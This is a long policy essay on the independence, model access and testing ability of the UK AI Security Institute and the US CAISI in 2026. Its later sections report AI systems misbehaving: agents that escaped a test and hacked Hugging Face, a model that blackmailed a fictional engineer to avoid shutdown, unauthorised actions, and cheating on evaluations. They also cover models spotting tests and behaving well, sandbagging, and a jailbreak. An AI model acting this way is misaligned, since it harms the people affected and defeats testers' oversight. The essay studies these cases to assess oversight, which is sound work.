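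Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a Pentagon official shows a pattern of treating AI safety as a national security matter, which needs secrecy and leaves decisions to the president. He said consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lose out. Others told the AP that being closer to Trump might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. But it isn't clear that the White House wants CAISI to lead. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of work on the safe release of new models. They only have to consult Commerce, through NIST.

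### Why the changes were so easy

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) explains why some public bodies are much easier to redirect than others. Politicians don't own the agencies they create, and their opponents will eventually take control of those agencies. A minister who worries about her successors can write an agency's purpose and procedures into law, so that changing them takes a new law.

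No statute fixes the purpose of AISI or CAISI. This let their governments set them up quickly in 2023, whereas legislation might have taken years. But it also let Kyle change AISI's remit by announcing it at a conference, and Lutnick change CAISI's in a press release.

The insecurity affects an institute's work even in years when nobody touches its remit. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that ministers drop any given subject. A study that takes five years then has a chance of finishing of

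0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 24%

If a statute cut the yearly risk to 5%, the chance would be about 77%. Without a statute, a sensible director will choose projects that finish quickly and that any minister would like. Attacks on a model's safeguards take weeks, and every government wants to stop terrorists. A study of how AI advice changes people's political views over several years would be a poor choice.

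Moe saw drawbacks to statutes. Opponents of an agency take part in writing its law, and they may agree to it only if its procedures are slow or its powers weak. Rules that protect an agency from future ministers also make it rigid. A law that had told AISI in 2023 exactly which tests to run would be useless by now, so a good statute would fix the institute's purpose and let it choose its methods. A statute would help less in Britain than in America, because a prime minister with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal a law.

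A statute also does not determine who runs an office. Congress created the office of national cyber director by law in 2021, and the Senate confirms whoever holds it, but Trump still removed Cairncross. A person familiar with the decision, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Protecting an institute's leaders would require further safeguards, such as a fixed term that ministers could cut short only for misconduct.

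The chances of a law are better than they were a year ago, though still poor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, or about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The bill would therefore probably have to suit the president, and the purpose it gave CAISI might not bind his officials very tightly, which is the kind of compromise Moe had in mind.

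### The defence of political control

Governments can fairly answer that this is how democracy should work. Citizens elect a government, and the government directs its officials. Parliament can question Kyle about bias, and voters can remove his party. If AISI's scientists could ignore ministers and set their own priorities, citizens would depend on a hundred or so specialists whom they had not chosen and could not dismiss.

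The answer to this view is strongest when ministers choose what an institute studies. They must decide whether the next £1 million goes to testing for biological weapons or for discrimination, and science cannot settle how much each matters. The answer is much weaker when ministers influence how test results are reported, because voters can judge a government's priorities only if the findings are reported honestly. The renaming of AISI was a choice of subject, which the government made in public and explained to a parliamentary committee. Informal reporting to the White House is more troubling because nobody can see whether it affects the subjects studied, the findings or both.

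Elections also give citizens little control over an institute's remit. A voter chooses between a few parties on hundreds of issues, and almost nobody will switch parties over this one. A minister who drops bias from the remit can expect to lose few votes even if most people disagree. Ministers can therefore lawfully act for citizens without knowing, or caring, what citizens think about AI testing.

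The case for the institutes concentrating on attacks is economic as well as democratic. Protection from attack is a public good, and some of the tests need secret information. Bias often has other remedies. A job applicant rejected because of her race can sue, and a company that buys a recruitment tool can pay someone to check it for bias.

But some harm from bias falls on so many people that nobody does anything about it. Suppose that employers use the same model to sort job applications, and that it unfairly costs each of two million applicants a 1% chance of an interview worth £200. Each loses

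1% × £200 = £2

Few applicants will ever know they lost £2, and nobody will sue over it, but together they lose £4 million. Citizens need a delegated monitor for losses like this, so bias belongs in somebody's remit even if it doesn't belong in AISI's.

An institute with a narrow remit may also do its work better. Suppose that a team needs 20 specialists before it learns much about any subject, and that each costs $250,000 a year. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people, enough for two teams. If it spread them over the six subjects in the table, it would have fewer than seven on each and would do none of them well. The argument is convincing for CAISI but less so for AISI, which has about eight times the money and could afford a team on bias. It does not support CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation, which adds to the remit and has little to do with testing.

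### What citizens want tested

Kyle claimed in his letter to Onwurah that the change brought AISI "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. If he was right, the change made AISI a more faithful delegate of the public, and most of the complaint about it fails.

The available evidence doesn't settle the question. An NBC exit poll in November 2026, reported by Lau and colleagues, found that more than half of American voters gave AI and data centres a lot of weight in choosing a candidate. The poll is strong evidence that people care about these issues but poor evidence of their views on testing, because a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill would give the same answer as one afraid of biological weapons.

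A remark by Narayan is slight evidence against Kyle's claim. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, he says the British public is rightly worried about jobs and the pace of change. Neither was among AISI's four subjects in 2023 or the security risks that Kyle listed in 2025. But Kyle's additions, fraud and child sexual abuse, are crimes that ordinary people already know and fear, and it would be surprising if the public objected to adding them.

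A better survey would make people choose. Most people will probably say yes if a pollster asks whether the government should test AI for bias, and they will say the same about weapons, fraud and everything else. The pollster could instead tell respondents that an institute can study only two of six subjects and ask them to pick. The list would have to include bias and jobs, and its order should vary because people tend to favour whatever comes first. Kyle's claim would look sound if bias came near the bottom in Britain, but if more people picked bias than fraud, he would have moved AISI away from the people it works for.

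The survey should also ask whether a minister's department, a body that answers to Parliament, or the developers should do the testing. Citizens might agree with Kyle that weapons and crime matter most but not want the results to go through the prime minister's office.

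## Does voluntary access hold when it is contested?

Giving access is easy for a developer that wants its models tested when nobody objects. We learn more about whether citizens can rely on voluntary access when a developer, or somebody with power over it, would rather refuse. AISI faced a mild case of this in 2024 and a much more severe one in the autumn of 2026.

### What access can mean

Access can mean anything from typing questions into a public website to holding a copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides it into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model prompts and sees its answers. Grey-box access also gives the tester some of the internals, such as the model's raw reasoning before it answers, or lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers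 everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves.

Deeper access allows better tests, but it also means that more could be stolen or leaked through a tester's carelessness. The table lists the main kinds of access and the largest risks that Hurel and colleagues see in each, with their ratings.

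| What the tester gets | What it adds to a test | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for ordinary users | Finding ways past the safeguards (high); copying the model by training another on its answers (medium) |
| Model without safeguards | What it could do for somebody who got past its refusals | A thief with the tester's login would have an unprotected model (no separate rating) |
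| Raw reasoning | How the model reached its answer | Copying, as above (medium) |
| Internal documents | Known weaknesses and how the developer trained the model | Leaks (high); helping a rival to rebuild the model (high for training methods, medium for test results) |
| Weights, to read | What happens inside the model | Theft (high); leaks (high) |
| Weights, to change | What the model does after retraining | Tampering and removal of safeguards (high) |

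The ratings come from expert judgement, informed by three workshops and published research, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The paper's main recommendation is to agree shared rules that would make deep access safe enough to grant. A reader might have expected it to exaggerate the danger of letting outsiders in, because Google, whose models AISI tests, supported the project and developers' staff took part in the workshops. The paper covers only private testers, and a government institute may be better or worse than they are at keeping secrets.

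The closest real case that Hurel and colleagues describe is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and a full copy, including the weights, ended up on a file-sharing network. A developer may therefore have an honest reason to refuse to hand over its weights. Citizens learn little from hearing that AISI "has access" to a model unless they know what kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI unprotected models and some internal documents, which is roughly the middle of the range of possible access.

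### What the agreements promise

Citizens know about the agreements mostly from summaries. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and officials from across government may take part through a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. NIST's summary leaves out how long before release a developer must hand over a model, whether it may withhold one, and what happens if it does.

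Even less is public about the AI Security Institute's terms. The institute has announced a new research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum usually records what both sides intend and gives neither a right to sue.

Publishing the terms would help only if they were precise. The EU's code of practice is public, and the companies that signed it promised outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. They also found no shared international standard, and describe access decisions as ad hoc.

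This vagueness protects developers. A developer that has promised to share its models "where practicable" can withhold one and say that sharing was impracticable, and nobody outside can tell whether it broke its promise. If it had promised to share the finished model, without safeguards, at least 14 days before release, outsiders could check whether it did.

### Disputes before the autumn of 2026

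In 2024, three of the four main developers reportedly failed to give the early access they had promised. That dispute was only about developers' willingness. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating closely with AISI. Perhaps they were slow at first because a new institute had little to offer them, and changed their minds when it started to find faults. But no government had asked them to refuse, so their cooperation was a fairly easy test of voluntary access.

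In June 2026 the American government objected just after Anthropic released Fable 5, the more widely available of its two most advanced models. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive had passed on to officials an Amazon researcher's report of a way past the model's safeguards that might help criminals carry out cyber-attacks. Anthropic answered that the same method worked on models that had been on sale for months.

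The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign users on 12 June, in a private letter. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former US official Chris McGuire explained that such a control can apply to people who use a model over the internet from abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence. British testers would presumably have needed one too, even if they had travelled to the United States.

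The shutdown that followed lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Commerce first eased it on 26 June by letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, the more restricted model. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The same day, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government the partners' names.

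### From 1 September to 12 October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, with relaxed safeguards, and AISI did not get it beforehand. At about the same time, AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had supplied before its public release. When the press reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office pointed to the GPT-6 Astra test in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro said it was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, but press reports from 2024 leave some doubt about that.

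On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She was worried about OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but her question applied equally to voluntary access. She asked for an answer by 18 September.

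On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources in attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

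The official's stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That is reasonable if a model can find weaknesses in software faster than people can fix them, and it would justify a delay. But a delay can do nearly as much harm as a refusal. If American officials finish only a day or two before release, AISI has time for only its lightest automated tests, and the developer has no time to fix any problems the tests find.

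The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story, with no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Narayan said in London the next day that the UK had worked closely with the US to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

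### What officials confirmed

Some of this is on the record. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a published letter that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing new models and that he had talked to the Americans about it.

Reports of the White House request rely on anonymous sources, including officials of both governments. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the day after it appeared. The officials had no obvious reason to invent the same story, so the White House very probably did make the request. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and both companies declined to comment.

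It is much less clear how much access AISI lost. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan's word "retain" suggests there was nothing to get back. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which matches the gap between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. That figure measures how long the public knew about the request, and is little evidence of how long AISI went without models. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 41 days before Narayan's speech. It may have missed nothing else, or all three models launched on 22 September.

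Narayan's one named example, Gemini 4 Argon, is also weak evidence, because Google made it and the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. He could truthfully have said that AISI was testing Google's models even if it had permanently lost access to the other two companies' models.

### Who withheld Mythos 5.1

Press accounts differ on why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which would make the decision Anthropic's. British officials told the paper that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that Washington would end up as the only reviewer of the most advanced AI. Politico suggested that Washington played a role, reporting that Anthropic appeared to have gone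 along with the White House so far and citing AISI's lack of the model as evidence.

The wording of Anthropic's announcement supports Politico's account. The company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more partners at home and abroad, which it would hardly need to do if the restriction were entirely its own. The June exemptions for Mythos 5 also went to a list of American organisations that the government had approved, and the release of Mythos 5.1 looks like the same arrangement made in advance.

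The main evidence against this is that OpenAI gave AISI its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same week. If American officials had been reviewing every new model first, their review should have covered this one. But the reported policy was only that Washington went first, so they may have finished their review before AISI got the model.

I doubt the less flattering explanation, that Anthropic was annoyed by AISI's recent post about actions that Mythos 5 took without authorisation. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and excluding every foreign organisation would be an odd way to punish one British institute. Still, an institute that loses access to the next model after criticising the last one has reason to be careful, as Tirole's theory of supervisors would predict.

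Anthropic most likely limited the release because the US government wanted it to, either at a specific request or because the company had learned in June what might happen otherwise. This is still a guess, because nobody has produced a request dated before 1 September. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, found that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. A voluntary arrangement allows this, whereas a company that refuses a legal demand normally has to give a reason that a court could examine.

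### Whether access has held since

OpenAI has continued to cooperate with AISI. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI as saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version. The access was also fairly deep, since AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) confirms. This is better evidence than Narayan's speech because the developer's and the institute's accounts agree with each other and with a published result.

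There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic. There seems to be no public confirmation that AISI received Mythos 5.1, or that it has done pre-release testing of any Anthropic model since October. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI plans more tests using other companies' models, and a result for a new Claude model would largely settle whether Anthropic is still giving access. Until then, the public knows only that access has held with one of the two developers the White House approached.

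The request came from the national cyber director's office under Sean Cairncross, and Jay Clayton replaced him after the test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody has published a written agreement that would bind Clayton to whatever Narayan negotiated in October. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models.

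### The second veto

AISI now faces a veto from the developer's home government as well as from the developer. So do the institutes of Japan, Canada and every other country that wants to test American models. CAISI does not have this problem, because its government is also the developers' government.

A British law would deal with the first veto but might do little about the second. Suppose that developers agree to nine in ten of AISI's requests, and that Washington lets eight in ten of those go ahead. AISI then receives

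0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of the models it asks for. A British law that made every developer agree would raise this to 80%, while a standing permission from Washington, with no British law at all, would raise it to 90%. The real rates are unknown, and with a more reluctant developer or a friendlier White House the law would be worth more. But no British law can take the figure above the share that Washington allows.

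How much a law would help also depends on whether the US government asks a developer to withhold a model or orders it to. In September, as far as anyone has reported, it only asked. A developer with a legal duty in Britain to share the model with AISI could have replied that it had no choice. That would be an advantage over the present arrangement, in which a company can withhold a model to please the US government without breaking any law.

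But the administration can respond to this reply by turning its request into an order, as it did in June within about a day of the call from Amazon's chief executive. If that order conflicted with a British duty, an American company would almost certainly obey the order. Breaking export law is a crime in the United States, where the company has its offices and staff, while it could escape the British duty by leaving the British market.

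The American government's power to control models under its export laws is itself open to challenge. Reddie points out that models like Fable 5 stay on computers in the United States while foreigners use them through the cloud, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. Mondaq calls Commerce's claim to this power novel. One of the two rules Commerce relied on concerns the risk of goods being diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange reason to keep a model from a British government laboratory. A court might well agree with these objections. But Anthropic switched its models off instead of waiting for a ruling, and a company with a new model to sell will rarely want a long lawsuit against its own government.

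Diplomacy probably got AISI further than a statute would have. Narayan lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph, and credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Bloomberg, cited in The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models, so Washington also stood to gain from letting it continue.

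Few countries could repeat this. Kenya also belongs to the international network, but it has no comparable institute to offer and no king to host the chief executives. The reversal, as reported, covered only Britain, so people elsewhere benefit only if AISI publishes the problems it finds or the developer fixes them. Because Britain won access as a favour, its ministers also have a reason not to annoy the White House, just as an institute that fears losing access has a reason not to annoy a developer.

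Commerce could make AISI's access firmer by putting it on a standing list of exempt organisations, having shown on 26 June that it could exempt organisations by name. The next administration could still revoke a written exemption, but it would have to do so formally, whereas in September an official apparently needed only to make an informal request to two companies.

### A public list of releases

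The institutes could remove most of the uncertainty about the autumn of 2026 by publishing a list of major model releases, with the date and depth of their access to each. The table below is such a list for AISI, pieced together from press reports and official statements.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release | Known depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September, to US organisations | No | None |
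| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | From 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office | Safeguards off in the cyber test published in December |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September, restricted | Testing by 12 October; start date unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Mid-November | Yes, according to OpenAI | Safeguards off in the cyber test |

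A proper list would have a row for every model and a column for each institute, including CAISI and the EU's AI Office. It would give the date testers first had the model, its release date, and whether they could test it without safeguards, see its raw reasoning or read internal documents. If an institute did not get a model, the list would record whether it had asked and who refused. AISI and CAISI could fill in most of this from their own records. Developers might object that the dates would reveal their plans, but the institutes could add each model only after its release. The list need not contain test results.

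The most useful column would be depth of access, because AISI could truthfully say it had tested all of a developer's models even if it received each one only three days before release, with the safeguards on.

Citizens would also need to see a long run of releases before they relied on the arrangement. Suppose that AISI's access really fails for one model in five. The chance of seeing five releases in a row with access is still

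0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

and it takes 14 in a row to bring the chance below 5%. Even 14 would be too few if they all came during a friendly spell between London and Washington, since a single White House decision can affect every American developer at once. The rows that matter most are those from weeks when the two governments were quarrelling, and so far the list has one such period, with three of its four models unconfirmed.

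## Can the institutes judge what they are shown?

AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but early access does citizens little good if the testers can't work out what a model can do or spot an incorrect safety claim.

### Budgets, staff and the right comparison

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. DSIT, the technology department that housed the institute until July 2026, called it the world's leading government capability in the field. The claim is plausible because the American institute has much less money, though departments tend to praise their own units.

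Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In June a House committee considered a bill that would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, and a draft of a larger bill would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets.

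A headcount doesn't show how long people stay, and AISI's account of its resources leaves out pay and turnover. Turnover could greatly reduce a team's capacity. If specialists stay for three years on average and a recruit needs six months to become useful, a team of 100 has to replace about 33 people a year. It loses about 17 person-years of work, a sixth of its capacity, while the replacements learn the job. If people stay for only 18 months, it loses a third of its capacity.

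The largest developers spend billions of dollars a year, much of it on computing power. AISI's budget is less than 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year. But an institute only has to check what a developer claims about its model, much as an accountant can check a company's books without being able to run the company. The developer has to invent training methods, train the model and run it for millions of customers.

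Some claims are harder to check than others. If a developer warns that its model can break into a corporate network, one successful attempt confirms it. If the developer claims that the model can't, or that nobody can get past its safeguards, testers have to try attacks until they run out of time or ideas. They need to search about as hard as the attackers will, so an institute should compare its resources with an attacker's. A typical successful run through the Zero Energy network cost AISI $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, AISI can outspend most criminals on cyber tests, though probably not a hostile state.

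### What the cyber tests have measured

The best public evidence of AISI's skill comes from cyber-security. Before Zero Energy, AISI built two simpler simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete a 32-step attack. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

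Long attacks are demanding because errors accumulate. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, and couldn't retry, would finish

0.95³² ≈ 19%

of its attempts at The Last Ones. To finish 60% it would need to get each step right about 98.4% of the time. Real models can retry, so their reliability on each step may be lower than that.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but too few to rank models. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap of three successes or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

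AISI also estimates how fast these abilities grow. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for a reliability of 80%. A model that can do one-hour tasks today would, a year from now, have successors that can do tasks of

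2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 hours, or 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 hours

depending on which estimate is right. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new one.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, so AISI's estimate is probably not a quirk of its own tests. But AISI nearly halved its estimate within three months, and the new models soon improved faster than even the revised estimate implied. AISI is much better at measuring what models can do now than at predicting what they will do next year.

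In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint, preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI reported that the model trails the leading closed American models on cyber ability. The institutes could keep assessing open-weight models even if developers stopped cooperating. The result also suits the US government, which has told CAISI to track how American AI compares with its rivals'. AISI's involvement makes the finding more credible than if CAISI had reported it alone. The assessment would be stronger if each institute had tested the model separately before comparing results.

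### Checking other people's claims

Some of AISI's most useful work has criticised weak evidence. In July 2025 it published a report on scheming evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly pursue aims that its users don't share. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking a control condition, and leading to exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' sign language.

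An Anthropic experiment from that May illustrates the problem. Its researchers gave each model access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair, and newspapers reported that AI resorts to blackmail. Few made clear that the researchers had been trying to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like.

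A safety institute gains attention and money when people are worried about AI, so it has some reason to leave alarming research unchallenged. AISI's willingness to challenge such research is good evidence of both competence and honesty, although the report also pleased people in industry and government who thought the dangers were exaggerated.

CAISI has shown less in public. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Lack of talent is an unlikely explanation, because CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A small budget could explain the difference, or CAISI may be sharing its findings privately.

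### Short tests and low ceilings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced systems in the two years to December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is about one every three and a half weeks, and an in-depth evaluation of one model can take several weeks. In the autumn of 2026 AISI also had to catch up because it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own.

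AISI's answer to the shortage of time is to start with quick automated tests and to go deeper only if they turn up something worrying. The danger is that a miss at the start ends the inquiry. Suppose that the quick tests catch 70% of dangerous new abilities, the standard tests confirm 90% of those, and the most intensive tests confirm 95% of what is left. The whole process then catches

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 60%

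and most of the loss comes from the cheapest tests. In 2024 the AI Security Institute called it an open question how well quick tests can stand in for thorough ones. Expert attacks on a model have a similar weakness, since testers usually try each scenario only once.

A test also can't rank models or show how fast they are improving once every new model passes it. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite.

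AISI could still calculate a time horizon only because it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps the scores below 100%, but it also makes the models look weaker than they are. In July, AISI reported that raising such limits changed how capable models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be moving. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This is a particular problem for CAISI. Checking a model costs less than building one, but the cost rises as models become able to use more computing power.

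Harder tests take time to make. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, long enough for the length of task that models can manage to double at the rate AISI estimated in February. GPT-6.2 Astra then completed the attack in all 12 attempts, so the test was already at its ceiling when AISI published the results.

In October, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee advanced systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building and testing their models. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. An institute that first sees a model two weeks before its release would have been too late to prevent that, however skilled its staff. AISI proposed working with developers on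 better technical practices, which might later become formal standards, but said it did not want to make them compulsory.

### Models that can tell they are in a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted heavily on the road. An AI model that can detect that it is being tested could mislead testers in the same way, even if nobody programmed it to.

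Models can already learn a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. It therefore had the information it would need to change its behavior, but this doesn't establish that it did.

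The effect on test results could be large. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises a test 80% of the time and then behaves well. In tests it misbehaves only 0.2% of the time. The chance of seeing no bad behaviour in 300 test runs is

0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A model that causes harm in 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 test runs without harm if it never recognised a test. So 300 clean runs are good evidence against a 1% rate of harm if the model can't recognise tests, but very weak evidence if it usually can and behaves safely when it does. At a 1% rate, a model used for a million tasks a day would cause 10,000 harmful incidents in that time.

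Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knows the network is simulated. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten ways of detecting sandbagging. It used an "auditing game", in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

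Errors can also make models look too capable. In all of its cyber evaluations, AISI found that models sometimes cheated by reaching the goal in a way the designers had not intended. Counting a cheat that exploits a flaw in the test makes the score too high, but excluding one that would also work on a real network makes it too low. Somebody therefore has to read the records and decide which cheats should count.

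Even an honest result may not carry over to ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is hard to ensure that results mean much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that uncertainty grows as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Developers have similar doubts about their own tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November paper in which Anthropic argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

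Finding a danger is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out of a model nearly everything a determined attacker might. When testers find no danger, their report would be more useful if it included how long they had, how much computing power they used and which attacks they tried, so that readers could judge how hard they had looked.

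### Hiring from developers

People who have worked for a developer know which internal records to ask for and which tests a company under pressure is likely to skip. AISI has hired several of them into senior posts. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

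Hiring from industry also carries a risk of capture, and the people hired may own shares in their old companies. Selling the shares would remove one conflict of interest. Keeping staff away from tests of their former employer's models would reduce the other conflicts, but those tests would lose relevant expertise. Suppose AISI has 12 specialists in attacking safeguards, two of whom came from OpenAI. Excluding them from an OpenAI test would remove only a sixth of the team, but those two know the most about how OpenAI's safeguards work. As a compromise, they could advise on what to test while others run the tests and write the report.

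A move in the other direction has already caused a row. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest in her September letter to Narayan. She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step back from particular decisions. Clifford then resigned from ARIA, and Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

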